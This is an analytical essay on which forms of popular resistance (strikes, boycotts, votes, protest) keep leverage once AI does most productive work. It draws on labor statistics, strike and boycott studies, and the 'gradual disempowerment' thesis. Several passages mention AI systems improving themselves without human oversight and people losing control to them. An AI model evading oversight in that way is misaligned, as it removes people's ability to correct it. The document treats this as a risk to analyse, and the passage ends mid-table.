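# Which forms of resistance remain effective once withheld human labor no longer threatens production

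## What firms and states need from people, and how refusal becomes leverage

People without high office or great wealth put pressure on companies and governments mainly through strikes, boycotts, votes, protests and civil disobedience. Each involves a refusal. Strikers stop working, boycotters stop buying, and voters withdraw their support from whoever governs them. Protesters gather in public and refuse to carry on as normal, and people who practice civil disobedience openly break a law, usually because they think it or a policy behind it is unjust. These refusals give people leverage because companies and governments need something that people normally supply. A car factory cannot make cars without workers, and a government cannot enforce a curfew if its soldiers stay in their barracks.

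If artificial intelligence (AI) comes to do most productive work, employers will lose little when workers walk out. The effect on other forms of resistance depends on how much each relies on people's work. A boycott needs people with money to spend, and most people get their money from a job. Elections work only if governments leave office when they lose, and governments may do so partly because they need a cooperative workforce.

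*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, an essay on an internet forum, argues that AI puts the balance of power between citizens and rulers at risk. Public worry about AI and democracy has mostly concerned deepfakes, bots and the manipulation of opinion, which the essay says leave that balance roughly where it was. It describes the period since industrialization as historically unusual because factories gathered workers in cities, where they could organize, and states came to need whole populations to pay taxes and be willing to fight. Ordinary citizens gained many ways to put pressure on firms and states by refusing to cooperate. The essay offers this as a hypothesis and concedes that no single theory of what caused democracy is generally accepted. But AI developers are now building systems meant to carry out long tasks with little supervision, so one of the conditions behind that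 leverage may be about to change.

### Six things that people supply

A target's dependence is its need for something that people supply. Six kinds matter for resistance.

| What people supply | Who needs it | How people withhold it | What the target could use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Firms, and states as employers | Strikes | Machines or other workers |
| Spending | Firms | Boycotts | Other buyers, such as businesses, governments and foreign customers |
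| Taxes | States | Tax refusal, a form of civil disobedience | Taxes on AI companies, or income from oil |
| Military and official service | States | Disobeying orders, resigning, deserting | Other units, autonomous weapons, automated offices |
| Everyday obedience | States, and firms that rely on public order | Civil disobedience and mass protest | Surveillance and force |
| Votes | Elected governments | Voting for somebody else | Rigged elections, or none |

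*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) covers most of the state's needs on this list and stresses how much of government depends on voluntary compliance. Even tax collection would break down if officials had to force every payment. Autocrats can govern with less consent, but they too need people to staff the police and the army.

Some of the six depend on others. Wages fund most household spending and much of the tax households pay, so when work loses its value, spending and taxes shrink too. Service, obedience and votes do not depend directly on wages. A government that had no use for its citizens' work could still need its soldiers to follow orders.

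Protest can work through several of the needs in the table at once. A march may do a government little direct harm, but it interrupts traffic and trade, shows politicians how people may vote, and forces commanders to find out whether the police will act. Governments depend on votes because a rule removes the loser from office, not because votes produce anything a government could run short of. Why losers follow that rule is a separate problem.

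### When a target gives in

Leverage is the ability to make a target concede because a refusal would cost it more than conceding. Suppose that a union or a consumer group makes a demand and backs it with a refusal. The target can grant the demand, wait until people give up, or suppress the refusal through dismissals, court orders or force. It has reason to concede only if conceding is the cheapest of these:

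**C < (1 − s) × L × T  and  C < R**

- **C** is the cost of conceding. It covers the higher wage bill or the abandoned policy, plus any further demands that the target expects to invite by giving in.
- **L** is the loss the target would suffer on each day of the refusal if nobody and nothing could stand in for the people refusing.
- **s**, the substitution share, is the fraction of that loss which the target can avoid by using machines or other people. It runs from 0, when the people refusing are irreplaceable, to 1, when the target loses nothing by their absence.
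- **T** is the number of days the refusal lasts. The target has to choose before it knows this number, so in practice it acts on a guess about how long people can hold out.
- **R** is the cost of suppressing the refusal. Besides the pay of lawyers and police, it includes the anger that repression provokes and the risk that the enforcers (the police, soldiers and officials who carry out a government's orders) will not cooperate.

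The total cost of waiting out the refusal is therefore (1 − s) × L × T. Because the terms are multiplied, a high substitution share s weakens the effect of both L and T. A larger strike fund lengthens T and a better-organized union raises L, but both add little to the cost when s is close to 1. Small demands can still succeed, since C is small too.

R affects leverage separately. A government that learns to identify organizers early and arrest them easily has reduced its citizens' leverage even if it needs their work as much as ever. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay on what AI does to popular power, offers a cruder formula in which a group has a say in politics if it can coordinate and can threaten either violence or a stoppage of work. Medieval peasants grew all the food but were poor, scattered and illiterate, so they could seldom use the power this gave them. Soviet workers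 could read and had telephones, but the essay suggests that surveillance and censorship still kept them from organizing. In the terms used above, coordination determines how many people join, which sets L, and how long they last, which sets T. Surveillance weakens coordination, so it lowers L and T as well as R.

The condition fits some refusals better than others. For a boycott, s is the share of lost sales that other customers make up. For soldiers who disobey, it is the share of the order that other units or machines can carry out. An election has no daily loss to add up, because the governing party's whole loss falls on one day, so the useful question is what the party would lose by ignoring the result. Even when the inequality holds, a target may not concede, because rulers sometimes prefer ruin to humiliation and managers misjudge how long a strike will last.

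### Full automation, partial automation and the present

The full-automation case is a thought experiment in which output barely changes if all people stop working. The substitution share for the whole workforce is then close to 1, and firms can wait out even a general strike at almost no cost.

This definition concerns output, so it is compatible with plenty of jobs. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* discusses economist Alex Imas's forecast that people who lose their work to machines will move into care, teaching, hospitality, crafts and other trades where customters want a human being. Everybody might have a job in such an economy, but according to the essay, a strike by all the world's podcasters would have no effect, and neither would one by personal chefs or craft brewers. These examples are somewhat selective, because Imas's list also includes nurses and childcare workers, and people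 would notice within hours if they stayed at home. As long as nobody can replace those workers, though, the economy is not quite fully automated.

Partial automation can instead increase the leverage of the workers who remain. If machines do most tasks but still cannot do a few, each worker who cannot yet be replaced may be able to stop far more production than any worker could before. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which the share of tasks that still need people falls to zero over a fixed period. Wages in the model rise at first, then collapse before the last task is automated. If leverage followed the same path, people who watched their pay for signs of a collapse would be falsely reassured while it rose.

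The United States at the end of 2026 is a long way from full automation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports that 163.6 million Americans had work in November. That was 59.3% of the population aged 16 and over outside institutions and the armed forces, down from 59.6% a year earlier. Unemployment was 4.0%. Hiring had gone flat, with payrolls falling by 6,000 that month after average monthly gains of 67,000. Businesses are producing more per hour of work without cutting total hours. The bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) shows that in the second quarter they used about 6% more hours than in 2017 and produced 27% more.

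The labor share, the part of income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital, has fallen. The same release put it at 52.9% of nonfarm business output in the second quarter of 2026, later revised to 52.8%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. A second measure, which covers the whole economy and counts only employees' pay and benefits, was 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) adds that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

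Most of the decline in workers' share of income came before the current AI systems existed, so these numbers should not be read as the effect of AI. A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the nonfarm series peaked at 66.2% at the end of 1960 and has spent most of the time since 2010 between 54% and 57%. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November that there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). But he saw signs of substitution among younger and less experienced workers and wanted the country to prepare for serious disruption.

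Workers' leverage depends on what employers would lose without their work, which the labor share does not measure. It records only what employers pay for that work. Poorly paid dockworkers, for example, can still close a port. The labor share may fall because workers bargain badly or because industries with few employees have grown, even if a general walkout would still stop nearly everything. It matters more for resistance that involves withholding spending or taxes, because a household with less wage income has less of either to withhold.

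### The argument that institutions serve people because they need them

Kulveit and colleagues explain most fully why it would matter politically if firms and states no longer depended on people. They use "gradual disempowerment" to mean that people lose influence over economies, states and cultures as these come to need people less, without AI systems suddenly seizing power. Their argument has six premises.

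The first is that economies and governments now serve human wants fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will. Markets reliably supply coffee to people who want it, but they have also been used to buy and sell human beings.

*Gradual Disempowerment* gives two reasons why institutions such as firms and states tend to serve people's interests. People influence them directly by voting, choosing what to buy and going on strike, and the institutions also depend on human labor and thought. A state that wants a productive economy and a motivated army has to educate people and keep them reasonably content, whatever its rulers feel about them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than direct action, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

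According to the third premise, both supports weaken as AI replaces people. Reliance on people weakens first, because replacing them ends it. People still vote and shop, but their choices have less influence. Unions face an employer who can use AI instead, and consumers have less money relative to everyone else. Elections may go on as before while the winners depend on AI systems to advise them and to draft and carry out laws.

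The remaining premises are that AI systems may act on the bad incentives in markets and politics more effectively than people do, and that trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when companies turn profits into political influence. The argument ends in catastrophe if all these systems drift away from human interests together, because people could then be unable to command resources or affect what happens to them, perhaps permanently.

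The study of resistance depends almost entirely on the third premise. Someone can doubt that the process ends in permanent disempowerment and still accept that strikes will lose force, since strikes could become useless even in a country that remains free and well governed. However, one step in the later premises also affects leverage. If a government taxes AI companies and supports its citizens with the proceeds, citizens keep their income but become dependent on the government, which no longer depends on their earnings.

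The argument here assumes that machines will keep getting better at replacing people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. If progress stalled while people still did a tenth of all tasks, those people might have a great deal of leverage. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the automation of such remaining tasks, because firms and states that keep people involved would lose ground to rivals that do not.

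Powerful organizations have two self-interested reasons to look after people. People bring in revenue as workers, customers and taxpayers, and they can threaten an organization's hold on power by voting or revolting. Schools and decent courts pay for themselves when they make a population more productive. Once most revenue comes from AI, that return disappears, much as it does in states that live on oil, and the threat to power becomes the only remaining reason to look after people. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing AI, concludes from this that governments should pass such taxes now, while they still have a reason to care about the people who would benefit.

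This version leaves out conscience, habit and party loyalty, which sometimes influence officials. It also proves less than it may seem to, because if revenue no longer gives rulers a reason to listen, the outcome depends on how credible the threat is without it, and therefore on elections, crowds and whether soldiers obey.

### Power that never rested on work

Some people have considerable power without having a job. In November 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 105.3 million Americans aged 16 and over who were neither employed nor looking for work. The adult citizens among them have the same vote as anyone else and can sue the government in the same courts. Retired people could not stop production, but politicians in most rich democracies are afraid of them.

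Legal rights in particular do not work through refusal. A pensioner who sues over a wrongly withheld benefit withdraws nothing from anybody, so the leverage condition does not apply. To get paid, she needs a government that obeys its courts and officials who carry out the order. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* borrows the phrase "protective belt" from researchers on democratic survival, who use it to describe the rule of law, civil society and organized parties together.

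The essay treats the idea as useful but raises the question of what makes the belt hold. Perhaps governments obey courts because defiance would cause strikes, capital flight and unrest, in which case people with jobs have been protecting people without them. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* makes a similar claim about office workers. Services account for roughly 80% of the French economy, yet strikes in the remaining fifth can paralyze the country, and this protects everyone else. Its author admits disliking the argument because it is so hard to falsify, since democracies could look perfectly healthy until the day machines take over the last material work. The same essay lists reasons its forecast might fail, in order of likelihood, starting with institutional inertia. Its example is retired people, who have great influence without jobs because the people who do have the jobs and the guns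 do not want chaos.

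## Strikes when most of the work can be done without the strikers

If people with jobs have been protecting people without them, that protection is only as strong as the threat to stop work. *There Is No Such Thing as an Illegal Strike* (Reddy, 2021) defines a strike as a collective, temporary refusal to work. Because the refusal is temporary, strikers can offer to return if the employer agrees to their terms, whereas people who resign for good cannot make that offer.

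### Scarcity power and position power

Some strikers are hard to replace, and some can stop far more than their own work. *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise* (Wright, 2000) is mainly about "associational power", which workers get by forming unions and parties, but it also describes "structural power", which they have simply because of their place in the economy. Its examples of structural power are tight labor markets and strategic locations in key industries. Beverly Silver's *Forces of Labor* turned these examples into separate categories. In plainer words than hers, workers have scarcity power when the employer cannot hire anyone else to do the job, and position power when a few of them can stop a whole system.

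A translator of a rare language may have scarcity power but no position power, because little other work stops when she does. Many people could learn a railway signaller's job in a few months, but the trains stop immediately if the signallers walk out. In the leverage condition, scarcity keeps the substitution share s low, and a good position makes the daily loss L large. Strikers also hold out longer if they have money from elsewhere. The socialist group rs21, summarizing Silver's theory, lists a good welfare state and relatives to live with among the things that make employers wary of a fight. A government that paid everybody an income out of AI profits would therefore help strikers hold out, but holding out achieves little once machines do the work.

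AI threatens scarcity power directly by adding a new kind of substitute for workers. Its effect on position power depends on how production is laid out. The best-known argument about this concerns coal.

### Coal, oil and choke points

In *Carbon democracy* (2009), Mitchell argues that coal helped bring about mass democracy because it moved through narrow channels. Miners dug it in a few regions, and railways, canals and ports carried it to nearly every factory and power station. The large numbers of workers at the junctions could cut off a country's energy. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners struck about three times as often as the average for workers in major industries. A wave of German coal strikes in 1889 pushed Kaiser Wilhelm II into supporting labor reforms. After the First World War, miners, dockers and railway workers acting together could threaten to stop everything that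 ran on coal. Mitchell thinks the fear of such stoppages helped push industrialists and their political allies into accepting welfare programs and universal suffrage.

Oil removed many of these choke points. It needed fewer workers for the same amount of energy, and they worked above ground, where managers could watch them. Pumps and pipelines did the job of the railways. Tankers often left port without a final destination, so if a strike closed one oilfield, companies could send them to another. Mitchell compares the coal network to a tree, with branches at each end and a single trunk, and the oil network to an electrical grid, in which the flow can switch around a blockage. After the Second World War, American planners diverted steel and Marshall Plan money to a pipeline for Saudi oil, partly to weaken Europe's coal miners.

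The main objection is that Mitchell credits the fuel with what people did. Labban (2013), in *Book Review*, raises it against the book-length version of the argument, published in 2011. In Labban's view, newspapers, parties and shared political ideas did much to turn scattered strikes into a movement, and Mitchell leaves them out. He also thinks Mitchell is selective about oil strikes, omitting those in Mexico in the 1930s that ended with the nationalization of the industry. And he wonders why governments and oil companies managed to interrupt oil networks if these were so hard to interrupt. *Linkages of oil and politics* (2019) offers another counterexample, the mass strikes of Iranian oil workers in 1978–79.

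Given that, I would not want to base a theory of democracy on the chemistry of fuel, but Mitchell's own cases still help show how workers in a strong position lost.

In 1948, Iraqi oil workers shut down the pumping station that supplied fuel to the other stations on the line. The company broke the strike by surrounding the workers with machine guns and armored cars and cutting off their food. In Haifa in 1936, the British instead broke a strike by replacing the strikers, using navy engineers to run the trains and Jewish workers to run the port and refinery.

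An automated economy could resemble either network. Software that can run in any of a dozen data centers is like oil in a tanker, because a strike at one site only moves the work to another. If all the data centers depend on one factory for a part, the people who still work in that factory are in the miners' position.

### One employer's arithmetic

Suppose a strike costs a manufacturer $10 million a day if nobody does the strikers' work. Both sides expect it to last 20 days, the union's demands would cost $60 million, and the strike cannot be suppressed. If the strikers are irreplaceable, waiting out the strike costs $200 million, so the employer concedes. If machines and other workers can prevent 80% of the loss, waiting costs $40 million, so the employer holds out. Waiting and conceding cost the same when s, the share of the loss prevented, is 0.7, because (1 − 0.7) × $200 million equals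 $60 million.

| Substitution share | Cost of a 20-day strike | Response to the $60 million demand | Length at which waiting costs as much as conceding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200 million | Concedes | 6 days |
| 0.5 | $100 million | Concedes | 12 days |
| 0.7 | $60 million | Either | 20 days |
| 0.8 | $40 million | Holds out | 30 days |
| 0.95 | $10 million | Holds out | 120 days |
| 1 | Nothing | Holds out | Never |

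The union in this example wins the same demand whenever s is below 0.7 and loses it whenever s is above that, so its record of wins would give it little warning that it was close to the threshold. It would learn more from the size of its settlements, because the largest demand it could win shrinks more gradually, from just under $200 million to just under $40 million at s = 0.8.

### What replacement has done to strikes

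The best historical test comes from a period when employers replaced strikers with other people. *Pitting the Working Class against Itself* (Isaac, McKane and Jacobs, 2022) analyzes 4,528 American strikes from 1881 to 1886, using records that federal agents collected by interviewing employers and workers. Strikers won at least some of their demands in 53% of the strikes. Employers brought in replacements in about 40% of strikes, which lowered the probability of success by roughly 33 percentage points, after adjusting for the strike's length, the type of demand, wages, industry and year. It made little difference whether the replacements were local or came from far away.

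Union backing raised the probability of success by about 14 percentage points. Strikes also did better when more of the workforce joined, when strikers had financial support, and when the walkout spread to several firms. Hiring strikebreakers lowered the probability of success by about as much as all these factors together raised it.

Employers chose when to send for replacements, so the 33 points may overstate or understate the effect of replacement. The figure would be too high if employers mostly sent for replacements when a strike already looked weak, and too low if they mostly did so when a strike was hurting them.

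Strikers could also appeal to human replacements to leave, which wouldn't work on machines. In 1881, the owners of a Newark foundry recruited 50 men in New York, who refused to work when they discovered there was a strike and demanded a day's pay for the journey. Policing affected how often such appeals could succeed. New York's police clubbed strikers and escorted replacements through picket lines, while Chicago's mayor kept his police from attacking strikers, and crowds persuaded or frightened many replacements into leaving. Replacements lowered a strike's chance of success by about 35 percentage points in New York and 21 in Chicago. Isaac and colleagues attribute the difference to policing, although the cities differed in other ways. A sympathetic mayor would help strikers less if their replacement were software already running in the workplace.

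American strikes lost much of their force long before today's AI, while employers still needed nearly all their workers. Massenkoff and Wilmers (2024), in *Economic Outcomes of Strikers in an Era of Weak Unions*, report that the number of workers taking part in strikes fell by 90% between 1970 and 2000. Using a survey that follows the same people over time, they find that strikers gained 5–10% in wages before the 1980s and nothing on average since. Other surveys and union contracts show the same pattern for hours and benefits. A strike that only prevented a pay cut could look like a failure in these data, and the few unions that still struck may have been the desperate ones. Massenkoff and Wilmers attribute part of the change to structural shifts in the labor market.

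American law lets employers permanently replace people who strike over pay and conditions, but not people who strike over an employer's unfair labor practices. Gantt, a student at Harvard Law School, finds the law ambiguous about whether employers may permanently replace strikers with machines. The Supreme Court requires "legitimate and substantial business justifications" for refusing to take strikers back, and it has mentioned improved efficiency as a possible one. Gantt proposes that when an employer starts automating during a strike, courts should presume retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. This rule would do little for workers whose employer had automated most of the plant before the strike.

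### Why leverage may rise before it falls

Partial automation can give the remaining workers more leverage if the tasks are complementary, meaning that each is worth little unless the others are also done. An automated warehouse that still needs people to clear jams will stop if those people strike, even if its robots work well.

Suppose the manufacturer in the example had 1,000 workers, whose demands came to $60,000 each, and then automated all but 50 of the jobs. Those 50 workers can still stop the whole plant, so a strike still costs the employer $10 million a day, but a settlement now costs only $3 million instead of $60 million. The employer would concede at any substitution share below 0.985, up from 0.7. Each of these residual workers, the people doing work that machines cannot yet do, has far more leverage than any of the original 1,000. They are also easier to organize, and the same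 strike fund would support them for 20 times as long.

The 950 people who lost their jobs may want the 50 that remain, so automation can make the remaining workers easier to replace even as it improves their position. Those workers need to hold a choke point and have a skill that others cannot learn during a strike. The employer also has more reason to train managers as stand-ins, build a second site, or automate the last 50 jobs. Mitchell's oil workers each handled an enormous amount of energy and still lost to rerouting and force.

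There is little direct evidence of a rise and fall. The closest support in the strike records is Howard Kimeldorf's finding, cited by Isaac and colleagues, that American unions first took hold in industries where strikebreakers were hard to get. Employers in remote mining regions also used fewer strikebreakers than the national average, perhaps because they were so expensive to bring in. Both findings support the idea that irreplaceable workers have more leverage, but neither comes from following workers through automation until only a few remain.

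The remaining workers who can still stop production may bargain only for themselves, which would leave everyone else unprotected. In the 1960s, American dockworkers facing mechanization used their leverage to win job security for themselves. A strike on behalf of people who had already lost their jobs would be harder to win, since the strikers would be asking for much more than a raise for 50 people. In the 1880s, strikes over union recognition and work rules, or in sympathy with other workers, were more likely to fail than strikes over wages.

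### AI researchers as residual workers

The people who build AI may have this kind of power, because their refusal to work could in principle slow automation itself. They have organized in large numbers, but so far only by signing letters. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on July 28, 2026 with 1,134 signatures, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They do not ask anyone to slow down now, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Nobody threatened to stop work, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed, so the letter was hardly a confrontation between staff and management.

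Willison reports that Anthropic produces 80% of its code with its own coding agent, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies. But the share of code that AI writes is different from s, the share of the loss that a company could avoid if its researchers left. Somebody still has to choose the experiments and decide whether to believe the results, and if that work is complementary to writing code, the people who do it may have more leverage than ever. That leverage may not last. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reported that Anthropic warned in June that AI systems may soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight, at which point it would be too late for researchers to start a strike.

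The other terms in the condition are less favorable to them. A research strike does not stop a company from selling the models it already has, so L is small at first and grows only as the company falls behind. Conceding a slowdown could be extremely expensive, because rivals would carry on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the problem in its title: each company may do better by continuing whatever the others do, even if all would prefer a general slowdown. A strike at several companies at once would reduce this cost, because those companies would not gain on one another. Strikes in the 1880s also succeeded more often when they spread beyond one firm. But a joint strike would have to include enough of the world's leading laboratories, and some are in countries where organizing one could be dangerous.

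In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged people who prioritize safety to leave frontier AI companies. Resignations apply pressure differently from a strike. A company cannot bring people back by agreeing to their terms if they have set none, and those who stay may be the least likely to support a strike later. Resignations could still matter if enough irreplaceable people left, or threatened to leave unless the company changed course. Resignations may also alarm the public. The letter to the government relied on outsiders too, and some ordinary strikes depend on outsiders almost completely.

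### Strikes aimed at voters

A school district loses no profits when its teachers walk out, and it may even save on salaries. Hertel-Fernandez, Naidu and Reich (2019) explain that strikes by public employees generally work by putting political pressure on officials, which makes public opinion especially important. A walkout shows voters that teachers are unhappy enough to give up pay, and it gives parents a reason to complain to politicians.

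Strikes can backfire by lowering voter turnout. In *Teacher Strikes and the Demobilization of Republican Voters*, Lyon, Finger and Noh (2025) searched about 90,000 news articles and identified 716 American teacher strikes between 2007 and 2020. They compared changes in turnout in counties that had strikes with changes elsewhere. Turnout fell by about 3 percentage points among Republicans and 1 point among Democrats, although earlier research on protest had suggested that strikes would bring out supporters, opponents or both. Republican parents were 5 points less likely to vote in general elections and 8 points less likely in midterms. Nearby strikes had more effect, as did those lasting six to ten days.

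Lyon and colleagues trace the drop in turnout to lower support for the teachers' demands and voters' weaker sense that politics responds to them. Parents may have seen the strike as a private quarrel between powerful groups that left them to find childcare. An earlier study by Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found that parents who experienced the mass teacher strikes of 2018 became more supportive of the teachers and of unions. Both results may be right, since the 2018 strikes were unusually large and visible, while the 716 strikes cover 14 years. The lower turnout might even help teachers if it keeps more of their opponents at home. It is still poor evidence that strikes work by mobilizing voters, and a union that counts on mobilizing them has reason to worry.

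Turnout at the next election may also be too narrow a test. Reddy argues that the strikes of the late 19th and early 20th centuries, many of which looked like failures at the time, made the treatment of workers a public issue and prepared the way for the labor laws of the 1930s. Cornell and Dukes (2025), in *Strikes and the Struggle for Democracy*, likewise count strikes among the means people have used to build and defend democracies. Such influence can outlast a lost strike, but it is much harder to measure than a wage gain, and the strikers Reddy describes could also stop production.

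Under full automation, strikers could still get a message to voters, but a strike would lose most of what makes voters pay attention. Parents notice a teachers' strike because the school closes. If an AI tutor taught the lessons and machines looked after the children, the school would stay open. The teachers could still explain what they want, show how many of them want it, and, if they were being paid, show that they care by giving up their pay. People without jobs can do nearly all of that at a demonstration. The effect of either would depend on whether voters agreed and whether the government had any reason to fear those voters.

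## Consumer boycotts when households account for less of what firms sell

People who have lost their jobs cannot strike, but they still buy things. A boycott is an organized refusal to buy from a company, usually until it changes something it does. It may reduce the company's sales, and the bad publicity may damage its standing with investors, employees, regulators and journalists even if shoppers carry on as before. Lost sales seriously threaten a company only if households buy much of what it sells, but bad publicity can hurt even a company that sells nothing to households, such as an arms manufacturer.

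### Boycotts that work through publicity

Much of the evidence comes from Brayden King of Northwestern University, who studies protest against companies. In *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011), King collected 133 American boycotts from 1990 to 2005, each reported in at least one of five national newspapers. For 177 of the companies targeted, he compared the share price after the boycott was announced with the price expected from movements in the whole stock market. Over two days, shares fell on average 0.46% below the expected level.

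This loss was small, but it grew with publicity. When newspapers covered a boycott again, the company's share price did about 0.7 percentage points worse for each earlier article. Companies that ranked high on *Fortune* magazine's list of admired firms lost less at first but then received 4.4 times as much further coverage as unranked firms. Boycotts by large organizations got more than ten times as much follow-up coverage as those by informal groups.

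Earlier studies that King cites found that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts won some concession. The rate for all boycotts is probably lower, since most never reach a national newspaper. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King 2008) found that companies conceded more often when media attention was high, especially if their reputation had recently declined. A falling share price weakly predicted concessions, but this link became statistically insignificant once King accounted for the number of articles. Managers may therefore have been reacting to the coverage. But journalists may also write more about boycotts that have a strong case, so the strength of the complaint could explain part of the apparent effect of coverage.

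Disney's experience in 1997 shows how a boycott might succeed without hurting sales. The National Hispanic Media Coalition called a boycott over the company's poor record of hiring Latino executives. Sales stayed strong, but the share price fell 3.48% below its expected level as coverage continued, and Disney eventually announced it would promote eight Latinos to senior positions. King and Sarah Soule had found something similar for protests against companies, according to BYU News' *BYU study stock prices drop when protests make headlines*. Share prices fell more when the press gave a protest more space, but neither the number of protesters nor the use of a boycott made a difference. This suggests that investors were not reacting mainly to lost customers.

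Companies can also answer bad publicity without conceding. McDonnell and King (2013) argue in *Keeping Up Appearances* that targeted companies often publicize charitable or socially useful work unrelated to the boycotters' demand. In 2011, King advised admired companies to concede early (Kellogg School of Management, *Boycotts and the bottom line*). By 2017, so many groups were calling boycotts that he thought targets might do better to wait until news coverage shifted to other subjects (Northwestern IPR, *Do Boycotts Work?*).

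### Boycotts that reduce sales

King also said in 2017 that the typical boycott has little effect on revenue, because shoppers tend to stick to their habits and many boycotters were never customers. For example, animal rights activists who boycott a fried chicken chain were not buying much from it before the boycott.

Some boycotts do reduce sales substantially. In 2003, Americans angry at France's opposition to the Iraq war boycotted French wine. Institutional Investor's *Consumer boycotts work* reports Chavis and Leslie's estimate, from product-level sales data, that US sales fell by 26% at the peak and 13% on average. Twenty years later, conservatives boycotted Bud Light beer after the brand worked with a transgender influencer. *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu, 2024) reports that sales fell by 28% over three months, with larger losses in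 Republican counties.

Other buyers can cancel out a boycott. When the head of the food company Goya praised President Trump in 2020, some Latino customers stopped buying its products, but Trump's supporters started buying them. Sales rose 56.4% in heavily Republican counties within two weeks, according to Axios' *The staying power of the Bud Light boycott* (2023), although the increase had disappeared after three. In the leverage condition, those supporters raised the substitution share s by making up for lost sales, which no comparable group did for Bud Light.

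The largest measured loss is Tesla's. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) uses monthly car registrations to compare Democratic and Republican counties before and after October 2022, when Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, bought Twitter. Because Tesla had been gaining ground in Democratic counties until then, the paper measures the break in that trend rather than a simple before-and-after change. A second method, which uses other electric and hybrid cars as a benchmark, gives similar results. By April 2025, Tesla had lost between 1 and 1.26 million American sales, or roughly 40–45% of what it would otherwise have sold. Nearly all the lost buyers chose another electric or hybrid car.

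Those estimates assume that Democrats' and Republicans' tastes in cars would otherwise have changed in the same way. New rival models that appealed especially to Democrats could account for some of the loss. But a German study of a more clearly timed event, Musk's endorsement of the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland in December 2024, also found a large effect. *Political Identity and Consumer Behaviour* (Buggle, Butschek and Tenschert, 2026) estimates that Tesla sold about 13,000 fewer cars in Germany than expected over the next six months, a shortfall of 63%. The estimate falls to 6,500 if the missing buyers all switched to other electric cars. Tesla owners in left-leaning districts were no more likely than other owners to put their cars up for sale, perhaps because selling a car is more burdensome than choosing a different one.

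Many of these buyers no longer liked the brand, but they belonged to no campaign and made no demand. The Tesla studies show how much business households can take away from a company, but they are weaker evidence of what organizers can achieve.

The effects of organized boycotts in 2025 are less clear. In September, the Disney-owned television network ABC suspended Jimmy Kimmel's talk show for six days over remarks about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Associated Press' *Disney and Hulu cancellations rose after ABC briefly pulled Jimmy Kimmel Live* (2025) reports estimates by the research firm Antenna that 4.1 million people canceled Hulu that month and 3 million canceled Disney+. The cancellation rate doubled at both services. But each also gained more than 2 million subscribers, according to TheWrap's *Disney+ and Hulu Cancellation Rates Doubled Amid Jimmy Kimmel Suspension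 Saga*, so the net losses were nearer 2 million and 0.8 million, respectively. StreamTV Insider's *Did the Kimmel kerfuffle cause Disney+, Hulu churn to double?* cautions against blaming the suspension for all of the increase. ABC also reinstated Kimmel before the monthly figures existed, so if customers influenced that decision, they did so through publicity or through early cancellations that only Disney could see.

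The retailer Target faced a 40-day boycott in early 2025 after it cut back its diversity programs. *Target can't get its footing after its DEI program demise* (Newman, 2025) reported that store visits had fallen for eight consecutive weeks. Visits were down 2.4% over the whole first quarter, according to Digiday. Target's chief executive also blamed weak consumer confidence and uncertainty about tariffs, and said the company could not reliably separate the causes. Although he had good reason to be vague, outsiders would also struggle to separate them.

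### The campaign to cancel ChatGPT

QuitGPT, a campaign that began in January 2026, asks people to stop using OpenAI's chatbot. Activists started it after records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a political fund supporting Trump. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reported 17,000 pledges early on. After OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon, American removals of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% and downloads fell by 13%, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* By then, the organizers claimed 2.5 million signatures.

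People did leave in measurable numbers, at least for a few days, but it is much less clear that OpenAI lost money. A 295% increase in app removals could represent many people or few, depending on how many remove the app on an ordinary day, and many of those who left may have been using the free version. Some probably reacted to the Pentagon deal without having heard of QuitGPT. *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) reported in early February, before the surge, that ChatGPT was already losing ground. The campaign later counted four million people who had taken action, but Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* explains that this total mixes signatures with social media shares and app data. None of these figures measures canceled subscriptions or lost revenue.

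Many of those leaving switched to Claude, a rival chatbot made by Anthropic. A boycott is easier to join when customers have an alternative, and it can hurt one company severely. But switching does little to the industry as a whole, because the money only moves from one AI developer to another.

### How a boycott shrinks with the household share

If households supply 80% of a company's revenue and cut their spending on its products by a tenth, revenue falls by 8%. If they supply only 20%, the same boycott reduces revenue by 2%. Profit falls by a larger percentage than revenue because the company still has to pay for its buildings and equipment. If the company makes $10 million in profit on $100 million of sales and saves 50 cents in costs on each dollar of sales it loses, the 8% fall in revenue reduces profit by 40%, and the 2% fall reduces it by 10%.

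| Household share of revenue | Revenue lost when a tenth of household spending stops | Profit lost | Household spending that must stop to cut revenue by 8% |
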